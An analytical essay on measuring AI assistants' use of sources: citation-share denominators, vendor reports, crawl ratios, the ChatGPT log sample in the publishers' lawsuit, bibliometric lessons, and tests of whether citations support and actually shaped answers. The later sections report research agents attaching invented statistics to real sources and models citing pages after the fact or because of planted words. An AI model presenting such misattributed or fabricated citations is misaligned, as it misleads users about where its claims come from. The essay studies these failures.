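The gardening service has lost half its appearances, but two of the three percentages haven't changed. In practice, citation share would probably change too, because assistants don't skip searches at random. If the assistant stopped searching for general advice but still searched for products, the service would lose share to shops even if the search engine ranked every page as before.

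The choice of denominator also affects averages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews for medical questions, reports an average of 7.70 sources across all 3,481 overviews, or 8.50 when the 327 that cited nothing are excluded.

A system can search the web and still give an answer without links. Chen and Koudas found no links in 95.8% of answers from Perplexity's Sonar because they counted only addresses linked in the text. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, reports that Sonar retrieves pages for every question. In that audit, 19.8% of answers from three developer interfaces had no sources, compared with 7.3% of answers to the same prompts from the corresponding consumer products.

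Answers without links can still influence what people buy. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand. A company that tracks only links would miss many of these recommendations.

### Reports from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google can count the links they show to real users, so they don't need to choose a sample of questions for their reports, but they do decide which counts to publish.

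Microsoft's AI Performance report, launched in February 2026, combines citations from Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some partners' products. A publisher can't tell from the combined total whether it lost citations in Copilot and gained them elsewhere. The report also includes "average cited pages", which Microsoft defines as the average number of different pages from a site that AI answers cite each day. An average of 20 over a 30-day month could mean the same 20 pages every day or as many as 600 different ones.

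In June, Microsoft added Citation Share, which it defines as a site's percentage of all citations shown for the same grounding query. This is the citation share used in the preceding sections, but with a separate denominator for each query. Microsoft counts competitors' citations in the total but doesn't name the competitors. The metric excludes answers that showed no citations, so a publisher can't use it to measure how often users saw its name.

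The shares are hard to combine because each has its own denominator. If a site gets 5 of 10 citations for one query and 100 of 10,000 for another, its shares are 50% and 1%. Their average is 25.5%, but the site has only 105 of the 10,010 citations, or about 1%. An owner who knows the site's citation count for each query can avoid this mistake by dividing the count by the share to recover the total. For example, 30 citations and a 6% share imply 500 citations in all.

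Grounding queries may also vary too much to track one by one. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice in a day, only 2.7% of the combined queries appeared in both sets. If Copilot's queries vary as much, one popular question could be split across hundreds of queries, each with its own small denominator. Microsoft now groups related queries into topics, which should help, but it provides only a sample of the queries.

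Google's first report gave publishers less information. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), published on June 3, describes impressions, meaning how often a site's pages appeared in AI features. Site owners can break these down by page, country, device and date, but the June report didn't include queries, clicks or a total for other sites. A rise in impressions could mean that Google preferred the site or that it showed more AI answers. Google also continued to count these impressions in its main search report, so adding the two reports together counts them twice.

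The clicks and query themes that Google added in December fill some of these gaps. They are especially useful to a publisher deciding whether to use Google's new opt-out, because the June report couldn't show how many visitors the publisher might lose by opting out.

### Server logs and crawl ratios

Publishers have their own logs of which crawlers visited and which visitors arrived from an AI company's site. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, combines the two into a crawl-to-refer ratio:

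crawl-to-refer ratio = pages requested by a company's crawlers / pages requested by visitors it referred

Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* reported that during June 19–26, 2025, Anthropic crawled 70,900 pages for every visitor it sent, while the French company Mistral sent ten visitors for every page it crawled. These ratios can change quickly. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put Anthropic's at 286,000 to 1 in January 2025 and 38,000 to 1 in July.

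The denominator leaves out many visitors. Cloudflare counts a referral only if the browser sends a header naming the site the visitor came from. Claude's app doesn't send one, and Cloudflare believes the same is true of other companies' apps. PPC Land, a marketing news site, says some links and in-app browsers also remove the header. If only one in ten visitors from Claude sent the header, the real ratio in July 2025 would have been 3,800 to 1 instead of 38,000 to 1.

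PPC Land therefore calls the published ratio an upper bound. That is correct if Cloudflare identifies every crawler, but a disguised crawler would be missing from the numerator, so the real ratio could be higher. Search Engine Journal notes that a ratio can also change simply because the sample includes different websites.

A newer Cloudflare dashboard identifies referrals by tags in the link's address instead, according to PPC Land, so its ratios may not be comparable with the older ones. It also separates crawlers that update a search database from those that fetch a page to answer a user's question. The separation is an improvement, because the older ratio could compare pages crawled for training with visitors who clicked on a search result.

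No version of the ratio measures how often AI answers use a site, because a search engine can crawl an article once and supply snippets of it for thousands of answers. If OpenAI's figure in the copyright case is right, the publishers' server logs would contain no request from OpenAI for over 96% of the copies the publishers allege.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers in that case have obtained a sample of ChatGPT conversations, which is much better evidence than their own logs. According to The Decoder, they first asked for 120 million conversations, partly to see how the use of their articles had changed over 23 months. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample leaves out conversations from business, education and developer customers.

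OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers. A magistrate judge rejected the idea, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, and on January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order to produce all 20 million. The full sample was far more useful to the publishers because it let them look for conversations that OpenAI's search could have missed, such as those in which ChatGPT paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied text.

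In its brief of September 4, OpenAI says its expert found 24 conversations in the sample of 20 million that reproduced the publishers' text word for word, a rate of 0.00012%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for random error, is roughly 15 to 36 conversations, or about 770 to 1,800 per billion conversations of the same kind.

The small number of matches helps explain why the Times wanted a larger sample. Twenty-four matches over 23 months is about one a month, too few to show a trend. At the same rate, 120 million conversations would have produced about 144 matches, or about six a month.

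OpenAI also lists rates from the publishers' own experts, ranging from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News papers to 0.000002% for The Intercept. It presents them all as similarly tiny, but they can't all have the same denominator. Even one match in 20 million conversations would be 0.000005%, so The Intercept's expert must have divided by something larger, perhaps individual messages or a bigger set of logs.

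Deleted conversations could also make the reported rate too low. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the suit began, and that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. Suppose a third of all conversations were deleted, and these contained copied text ten times as often as the rest. The true rate would then be ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4 times the reported one, or about 0.0005%, so word-for-word copying would still be very rare.

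But ChatGPT can use an article without copying it word for word. If the logs include what the browsing service received, researchers could count the conversations in which a Times article appeared in the search results, ChatGPT opened it, or the user saw a link to it. They could divide each of the three counts by all conversations, by those with a search, or by those about news. For example, if ChatGPT retrieved a Times article in 2,000 conversations, that would be 0.01% of the sample, but 1% of news conversations if there were 200,000 of those. The margin of error would be only about 4% of the estimate.

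Even a perfect count would describe ChatGPT as it was before December 2024. Amani and colleagues found that the share of replies with a search has risen steadily since then, so the sample would probably understate how often ChatGPT retrieves news articles today.

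## Sources a count cannot see: coverage bias and the lessons of citation indexes

Scholars had trouble with citation counts long before AI assistants existed. A citation index is a database that records which papers cite which others, compiled from the reference lists of the publications its owner chooses to include. The Science Citation Index (1963) made large-scale counting possible. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have spent decades working out what such counts miss.

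### The impact factor

The best-known number in bibliometrics is the journal impact factor, which Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information began reporting for journals in 1975, partly to help librarians decide what to buy. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, give the formula for 2016:

impact factor = citations in 2016 to anything the journal published in 2014–2015 / citable items it published in 2014–2015

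The denominator of a journal's impact factor counts only "citable items", which are research articles and reviews, but the numerator also includes citations to editorials, letters and news items. Suppose a journal publishes 100 articles and 50 editorials in two years, and together they receive 360 citations the next year. Its impact factor is 360 ÷ 100 = 3.6. If the editorials counted as citable, it would be 360 ÷ 150 = 2.4. If 30 of the citations went to editorials, the articles averaged 330 ÷ 100 = 3.3 citations each, which neither calculation gives.

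Larivière and Sugimoto recalculated the 2016 impact factors of six journals, using only citations they could link to citable items. The official figures were higher than theirs by 10% for *Cell*, 21% for *Nature* and 27% for *Science*. Not all of that difference is inflation, because over half of the extra citations to *Nature* and *Science* had errors, such as a wrong page number, that kept them from matching any particular item. Most of those citations were probably meant for real articles.

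A journal could raise its impact factor a lot by having items reclassified. In *The Impact Factor Game* (2006), the editors of *PLoS Medicine* describe their talks with Thomson Scientific, which then owned the index. During the talks, the journal's likely impact factor ranged from less than 3 to as much as 11, based on the same articles.

*Current Biology*'s impact factor rose from 7.0 to 11.9 in one year. *Deep Impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) found that most of the rise came from a smaller denominator.

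| Edition | Citations | Items from 2000 | Items from 2001 | Items from 2002 | Impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 7,231 | 504 | 528 | – | 7.0 |
| 2003 | 7,551 | – | 300 | 334 | 11.9 |

Between the two editions, the number of citable items from 2001 fell from 528 to 300, although 2001 was already over. With the original 528, the 2003 figure would have been 7,551 ÷ 862 = 8.8. Rossner, Van Epps and Hill (2008), in *Show me the data*, add that the journal was publishing more articles overall. They suspect a negotiation, but details of such negotiations are not public. Reclassification can also lower a journal's figure. According to *Impact Factor* (2012), the figure for *The Lancet* fell from about 17 to about 12 after it began peer-reviewing some of its letters in 1997, which made them citable items.

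An auditor of AI answers could easily make the same mistake by counting all the links to a newspaper's site and dividing by the number of news stories it published. A newspaper with a popular recipe archive would then appear to have very influential journalism. Promptwatch leaves out answers written without a search, which also resembles reclassifying editorials because it shrinks the denominator but barely reduces the numerator.

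The average impact factor also rose from 1.1 in 1997 to 2.2 in 2016. The publisher Wiley announced that 58% of its journals had raised their impact factors in a year, but so had 56% of all journals. A website that reports a jump in ChatGPT citations in August 2026 needs a similar comparison with other sites, because ChatGPT nearly doubled its links per answer that month.

### What the indexes leave out

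An index has coverage bias if it includes some kinds of source at a higher rate than others. Suppose researchers write 600 papers in English and 400 in Portuguese, and an index includes half of the English papers and 5% of the Portuguese ones. It then holds 300 English papers and 20 Portuguese ones. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that 94% of the research was in English, when the true figure is 60%.

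To measure the bias, researchers need to compare the index with a fuller list. Mongeon and Paul-Hus (2015), in *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus*, used Ulrich's, a directory that listed 63,013 active academic journals. Web of Science, the successor to Garfield's index, included 22% of them, and Scopus, its largest competitor, included 32%.

| Field | Share of Ulrich's journals | Share of Web of Science | Share of Scopus |
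|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and engineering | 27.5% | 42.7% | 32.9% |
| Biomedical research | 21.2% | 27.4% | 30.6% |
| Social sciences | 36.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Arts and humanities | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Both indexes overrepresented English-language journals in all four fields. They also overrepresented journals from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, where several of the largest academic publishers are based. But a journal's country is a poor guide to where its authors work. Authors in China wrote 13.7% of the articles in Web of Science, while Chinese publishers owned 2% of the journals.

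Newer indexes include more languages. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) gives figures for three indexes, and *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) covers a free index launched in 2022. The two studies cover different years, but the differences in language coverage are large.

| Index | Share in English |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 96% |
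| Scopus | 90% |
| Dimensions | 86% |
| OpenAlex, by its own labels | 75% |
| OpenAlex, after correction | 68% |

The correction was necessary because OpenAlex uses a program that guesses a paper's language from its abstract, or from its title if there is no abstract, and many papers in other languages have English abstracts. Céspedes and colleagues checked the language of 5,747 articles by hand and estimated that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles and 4 million Russian ones as English. An auditor who infers the language of cited web pages from their titles could make a similar error.

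A bigger index doesn't necessarily have more of everything. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that OpenAlex had fewer publications from China than Web of Science did for 2016 to 2020.

The difference between two indexes can also disappear if researchers compare only the papers that both include. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared OpenAlex and Web of Science this way and found that each index listed over 99% of the shared articles and reviews as English. The study warns that this understates other languages, especially in OpenAlex, because a paper had to be in Web of Science to qualify. AI audits have the same problem when they use outside ratings. Zhang and colleagues rated the credibility of cited sites with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers only news sites, so their results can't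 describe the credibility of the shops, forums and company pages that assistants also cite.

### Using references to find the gaps

No list of the world's research is complete, so the bibliometrician Henk Moed used a measure that needs only the index itself:

internal coverage = references to items in the index / all references in the indexed papers

If 100 indexed papers contain 3,000 references and 2,100 of them lead to other items in the index, internal coverage is 70%. The other 900 are to work the authors considered worth citing but the index doesn't include. Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024) report in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* that Moed found internal coverage of about 90% in molecular biology and biochemistry, and far less in the arts and humanities. *Frozen Footprints* (2008) gives 80% for molecular and cell biology, 55% for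 mathematics and 23% for computer science. Comparing the citation counts of a biologist and a computer scientist in such an index would be very unfair to the computer scientist.

This measure also has a denominator problem. Culbert and colleagues examined 16.8 million publications that appear in Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex. When they counted all references, internal coverage was 77.4% for Web of Science and 77.0% for Scopus. When they counted only references to work published since 1996, it was 81.6% and 87.6%. Scopus mainly covers work from 1996 onwards, so the restriction removed many of the references it was missing.

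OpenAlex scored about 83% on the second measure, even though it has more than three times as many records as either competitor. Most of its additional records must be works that these 16.8 million publications rarely cite, although OpenAlex may also fail to recognise some references to papers it does include. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) similarly found that including the works missing from Scopus barely raised countries' citation totals.

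Those extra records may still matter a great deal to the people who use them. If no indexed paper cites a Brazilian farming journal, the journal adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator of internal coverage, however many Brazilian agronomists read it. An index could therefore have internal coverage of 100% and still leave out a whole country's journals.

Auditors could adapt the method to AI answers. Suppose an assistant cites 200 news articles, which credit other outlets for information 500 times. If 350 of those credits go to outlets that the assistant also cites somewhere in the sample, its internal coverage is 70%. The other 150 credits would give the auditor a list of outlets whose reporting may be reaching users second-hand. But the list would leave out any local newspaper that the cited articles never credit.

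### Adjusting for the field

Papers in some fields collect far more citations than papers in others, so bibliometricians often divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. This is called field normalisation. If mathematics papers average 3 citations and biology papers average 30, a mathematics paper with 6 citations scores 2 and a biology paper with 30 scores 1.

The division also corrects for some missing data. If an index misses half of the citations to every mathematics paper, the first paper still scores 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. But the correction fails if coverage varies within a field. Suppose a history paper in English and another in Polish each have 10 citations, and the index records 8 for the English paper and 2 for the Polish one. If the field's recorded average is 5, they score 1.6 and 0.4, although they were cited equally often.

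The scores also depend on how the fields are drawn. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), most people use the subject categories that Web of Science gives to journals. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) compared these categories with three versions of source normalisation, which adjusts for how many references the citing papers contain instead of sorting the cited papers into fields. Two of the three versions generally did better than the categories.

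Very narrow comparison groups cause a different problem. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (2018) describes a comparison with peer review in Britain's Research Assessment Exercise. Scores normalised by field correlated with the reviewers' judgments, but scores normalised by journal hardly did, probably because comparing papers only with others in the same journal hides differences in quality between journals.

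Microsoft's Citation Share has the same weakness, because a site can have a high share for an obscure query that few other sites address.

Source normalisation is easier to apply to AI answers. An auditor can give each answer one point, split equally among its links. ChatGPT cited about twice as many pages for Allaham and Diakopoulos' environmental questions as for their political ones, so each environmental link would count about half as much. This method keeps answers with many links from dominating the total, but it can't count sources the assistant used without citing.

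### What a citation means

Garfield argued that if scientists cite a journal often, they do so because they find it useful. Critics reply that authors also cite papers that made little difference to their work. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their references and asked how much each had influenced the research choices in their paper. The lowest answer, "very minor influence", meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, so an author who chose it was close to saying that the paper did not rely on that reference.

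Authors gave 54% of their references one of the two lowest ratings for influence. Some of these references still made a small difference, because the second-lowest rating included those that had led the author to add a sentence or so. Authors may also misremember what influenced them. Still, if over half of scholars' own references had at most a small influence, it would be rash to assume that every link in an AI answer had a large one.

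Some authors may not even have read what they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to estimate how many. They examined a well-known physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. They concluded that most of these authors had copied the reference from someone else's paper. If the first person to make each error had read the original and everyone who repeated it had not, the share of readers is:

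R = different misprints / all misprints = 45 / 196 = 23%

They also built a model in which each new author finds the paper in an earlier reference list and then either reads it or copies the reference. Depending on the assumptions, the share who read it was 17% or 22%, and they settled on about 20%.

The calculation assumes that people who repeat a misprint haven't read the paper, but an author could read it and still copy the reference to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare. They also put the odds of repeating a misprint by chance at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but only 36 such errors are possible, so some of the repeats could be coincidences. Still, one misprint appeared 78 times, which is hard to explain without a lot of copying.

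Other estimates of how often authors copy citations vary widely. Broadus studied papers that cited both a well-known book and a reference whose title the book had got wrong, and found that 23% of them repeated the mistake. *Theory of citing* (2011), a follow-up to the misprint paper, argues that 23% underestimates copying because some authors probably copied the reference from a third source.

The misprint method would not work well on AI answers. When many authors make the same unusual error, they probably copied it, because they otherwise work separately. One model can generate the same wrong web address in thousands of answers without copying it from anywhere, since the same weights produce every answer. However, an auditor can remove a page and ask an assistant the question again, which is impossible with a scientist who has already written a paper.

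A scholar also chooses to include each reference, even if for a bad reason. Larivière and Sugimoto cite a survey of nearly 7,000 scholars in which 20% said that editors had pressed them to add irrelevant references to the editors' journals. An AI company's software may attach a link after the answer is written, so the link may not reflect any choice that shaped the text. Theories about why scholars cite therefore can't explain AI links, and counting those links doesn't measure endorsement.

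### Ideas too familiar to cite

Physicists use Newton's laws of motion without citing Newton. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." An idea becomes such common knowledge that people stop citing its source. Citation counts can therefore understate the influence of the most successful work.

*Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) used machine learning to find places where papers clearly refer to a discovery without citing the publication behind it. These hidden citations occurred in every discipline studied and became more common as a topic was discussed more.

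*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) treats obliteration as part of a broader pattern in which authors draw on more knowledge than their reference lists show. It suggests subtracting the number of authors who cite a paper from the number of people who have saved it in Mendeley, a reference manager, to estimate how often researchers decide against citing it. This estimate is rough because people save papers for many reasons. For AI answers, a retrieval log is a better basis for such an estimate.

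A model can repeat common advice it learned in training, such as mowing high to keep weeds down, without a link. This resembles obliteration, in which papers stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes common knowledge. Since assistants search mostly for things that change, link counts will tend to favour sites that publish news and prices over sites that explain basic facts, even if the model learned a great deal from the sites that explain basic facts.

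AI answers without sources differ from hidden citations in two ways. A program can find a hidden citation because it usually includes a recognisable name or phrase, but advice to mow high doesn't name anyone. Obliteration also happens mainly to famous ideas, whose origins a curious reader can easily find. A model may state an obscure fact without a source, and the user can't tell whether the model learned it from one website or a thousand, or made it up.

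### Blocked sites and unindexed journals

A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers and a journal that a citation index leaves out both get few or no recorded citations, but for different reasons. Scholars can read and use a journal whether or not the index includes it, so the index misses real influence. If a newspaper blocks an assistant from fetching its pages, the assistant may have no access to them when it answers, so the low count may be accurate for the newspaper's own site.

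If a newspaper has blocked an AI assistant, a count of zero citations doesn't show whether the assistant uses the newspaper's reporting heavily or not at all. The reporting may reach the assistant through a syndicated copy, as with the USA Today article that ChatGPT cited from Yahoo News. The model may also have trained on the newspaper's articles before the block.

An assistant might cite a paywalled article after receiving only its headline and a short summary. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) similarly lists barriers to access as one factor that can affect how deeply scholars engage with the work they cite. An auditor who compares publishers should therefore record which crawlers each one blocks and how much of each article is free. Otherwise, a difference in access could look like a preference for one publisher's journalism.

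### Languages and regions in AI citations

There is much less evidence about language and regional bias in AI citations than in citation indexes. The audit by Zhang and colleagues is one of the largest, but it relied on American trending topics, so it can't show whether someone in Kenya or Brazil would get local sources.

In the main dataset of Żatuchin's audit, Wikipedia had similar shares in the 11 languages where it led, from 3.7% in Polish to 5.7% in Finnish. These figures combine Wikipedia's language editions, so the similar shares don't show that assistants use much the same sources in each language. The Finnish figure would be the same whether an assistant used only the English Wikipedia or only the Finnish one.

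Żatuchin also measured how closely the type of source was related to the language of the question, using Cramér's V. This statistic is 0 if every language has the same mix of source types and 1 if the two are as closely related as possible. The result was very low, at 0.036. But 77% of the links were in a category called "other web", which could include both an Estonian news site and an American blog. An assistant could replace every local site in that category with an American one without changing the statistic. Żatuchin warns against concluding that language has little effect.

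In a separate dataset on brands in Poland, four recruitment sites received 637 of the 35,880 links, more than twice as many as the Polish Wikipedia's 297. Wikipedia led in Polish in the main dataset, but the two results are compatible. The questions were about different brands, and the comparison here adds four sites together but counts only one edition of Wikipedia.

The choice of brands affects the main dataset too. The study asked about companies from Slovakia and ten other countries, and a Slovak bank's website is the fifth most-cited domain overall, ahead of Reddit. The languages also have similar weights. Estonian questions produced 10,608 links and German ones 11,239, although German has far more speakers. The overall percentages therefore don't describe what a typical European user sees.

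Mongeon and Paul-Hus could show that citation indexes favoured English because they could compare the indexes with Ulrich's list of journals in every language. There is no equivalent list for the web, but there could be one for a small part of it. An auditor could take a national register of newspapers, ask assistants about local events in each region, and calculate what share of the newspapers they cite. If assistants cited 60% of the newspapers in the capital and 10% of those elsewhere, that would be evidence of regional bias in answers to those questions. To find the cause, the auditor would still have to check which newspapers block crawlers, which the search engine includes, and which covered the events.

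## Whether a cited page supports the answer, and whether the model used it

An auditor can check whether a cited page supports an answer by comparing the two. To find out whether the model used the page, the auditor has to change what the model reads and run it again.

### A test for support

Researchers often use a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under this test, a page P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

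The statement has to make sense on its own. In one example, a chatbot answers a question about George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". The auditor first has to expand this into the full claim that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports the claim, even though the reader has to subtract the dates.

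Readers can disagree about how much reasoning to allow. A page that lists the running times of three films supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. The definition therefore lets the auditor choose how confident the reader must be.

The test doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a page with a false claim supports any answer that repeats it. A page can also pass if it only cites another source for the claim, which *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls second-degree evidence.

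### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define two percentages:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even if it is obvious. Suppose an answer about lawns makes ten such statements. Four of them have one link each, and all four links support their statements. Precision is 4/4 = 100%, but recall is 4/10 = 40%. Another assistant puts five links on each of its ten statements, and one of the five supports the statement. Its recall is 10/10 = 100%, but its precision is 10/50 = 20%.

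Some statements need two pages to support them. If a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and cites a page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct if the pages together support the sentence.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human raters found an average recall (the share of sentences supported by their citations) of 51.5% and an average precision (the share of citations that support their sentence) of 74.5%. A journalist could accurately have reported either that about half of the sentences lacked support or that about a quarter of the citations failed to provide it. Engines with more accurate citations also tended to give answers that raters found less useful. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines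 copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

### Google's AI Overviews

In late 2025 and early 2026, the AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports the results for 1,609 answers that Google generated with its Gemini 3 model. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% did so and had support for every claim. So 61% failed to meet Webb's definition of "trustworthy", which is more than the 50% in the title.

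The result looks much better when counted by claim. The cited sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims. An answer fails if one of its claims lacks support, and these answers averaged three claims each. If every answer had exactly three claims and each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, 30% of answers would pass. The real figure is higher, partly because unsupported claims cluster in the same answers.

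The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, uses the wrong denominator when it reports that 37% of correct answers lacked full support under the older Gemini 2 model and 56% did under Gemini 3. Those are shares of all answers. In Oumi's data, 89% of the Gemini 2 answers were correct, so 37/89, or 42%, of correct answers lacked full support. For Gemini 3, the share was 56/94, or 60%. The article also describes an analysis of 4,326 searches, but this comparison used only the 158 questions for which Oumi had reliable data on both models.

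Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support, compared with Oumi's one in three. Oumi's method may explain part of the gap. It kept only answers whose links pointed to specific passages, and it checked claims against those passages instead of the whole page. If the evidence was in another paragraph, the claim counted as unsupported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

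### Research agents

Research agents are AI systems that search many times and write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cases in which the cited page supported the facts ranged among these models from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who sees a relevant page could easily assume that it supports the claim.

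The paper describes 130 research questions, but its rates of successful reports, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model and can't come from 130. The companies have also released newer models since the study appeared in May 2026.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, or a relative fall of 53%, though they describe it as about 42%.

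Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Their scoring could also explain part of it, because they judge each link separately. An agent that has read more pages may combine facts from several of them in one sentence, and each page fails because it supports only part of the sentence. Those links would pass under Liu and colleagues' rule. Onweller and colleagues also apply a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, although the agent may have meant it only for the last one.

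*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions two other benchmarks with different results. In one, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

A low score can also have more than one cause. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced the errors in three open-source research systems. In each system, several AI agents pass notes to each other before a main agent assembles the report.

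| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

MS-Agent's recall is less than half of AI-Q's, but it may invent less. If the errors are spread evenly over the failed sentences, about 8% of MS-Agent's sentences contain invented claims (71.5% × 11%), compared with about 13% of AI-Q's (41.3% × 31%). Most of MS-Agent's errors involve citations. For example, it sometimes cites its own internal notes instead of the web page they came from. TrajectoryKit's main agent often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

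Citation errors may be easier to fix than invented claims. In a larger test with 50 questions, AI-Q had 64.5% recall and 87.6% precision. When Hirsch and colleagues told its main agent not to use information without a citation, recall rose to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors are three to four points for recall and two to three for precision, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

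### Links that the model adds afterwards

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and an assistant answers "Berlin" with a link to a page that says so. The assistant may have read the answer on the page, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a page that agreed. The user would see the same link in both cases. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls the second case post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and causally affected it. Some systems write the whole answer before they search for pages to cite, so their links can't be faithful.

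To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite sources. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a few words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked again. The added words gave no information about the question, so a citation of the altered passage would suggest that the model was only matching words.

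Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the original answer hadn't cited it, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. The 57% is a share of these planted tests, although the abstract describes it as a share of citations. The denominators exclude tests in which the new answer didn't repeat the copied words. For random passages, the model cited the altered passage in 116 of the 936 remaining tests, which is 12% of those tests but 8.6% of all 1,344.

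The experiment had no control for how often the model would cite those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted that rate:

effect = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The control matters most for passages that the original answer had already cited. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of tests, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them for being cited. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of tests, which would look like very strong evidence of word matching if there were no control. When they counted only links for the same claim, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

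The rate without planted words was zero for retrieved passages that the original answer hadn't cited. The table also counts only links for the same claim.

| Question set | Claims tested | Links that moved |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 371 | 52 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 (2.9%) |

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

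Khan and Bhuyan's percentages show how easily a few planted words can redirect a link. They don't quite show that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, as the paper concludes. The share could be higher, because if the answer about Ledger came from the model's training and the model attached the right article afterwards, the link could stay where it was and pass the test. The share could also be lower, because a link that moves isn't always a fault. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the planted words really are in the altered passage, and the instructions were to answer from the passages.

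Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model. The agents' links moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The training rewarded correct answers whether or not the agents cited the right passage, so this result isn't surprising.

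### Removing passages with ContextCite

A more direct way to find out which passages a model used is to remove some and see what happens. Removing them one at a time takes as many runs as there are passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use fewer runs by removing many at once:

1. Split the text in the context window into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying. Set vᵢ to 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
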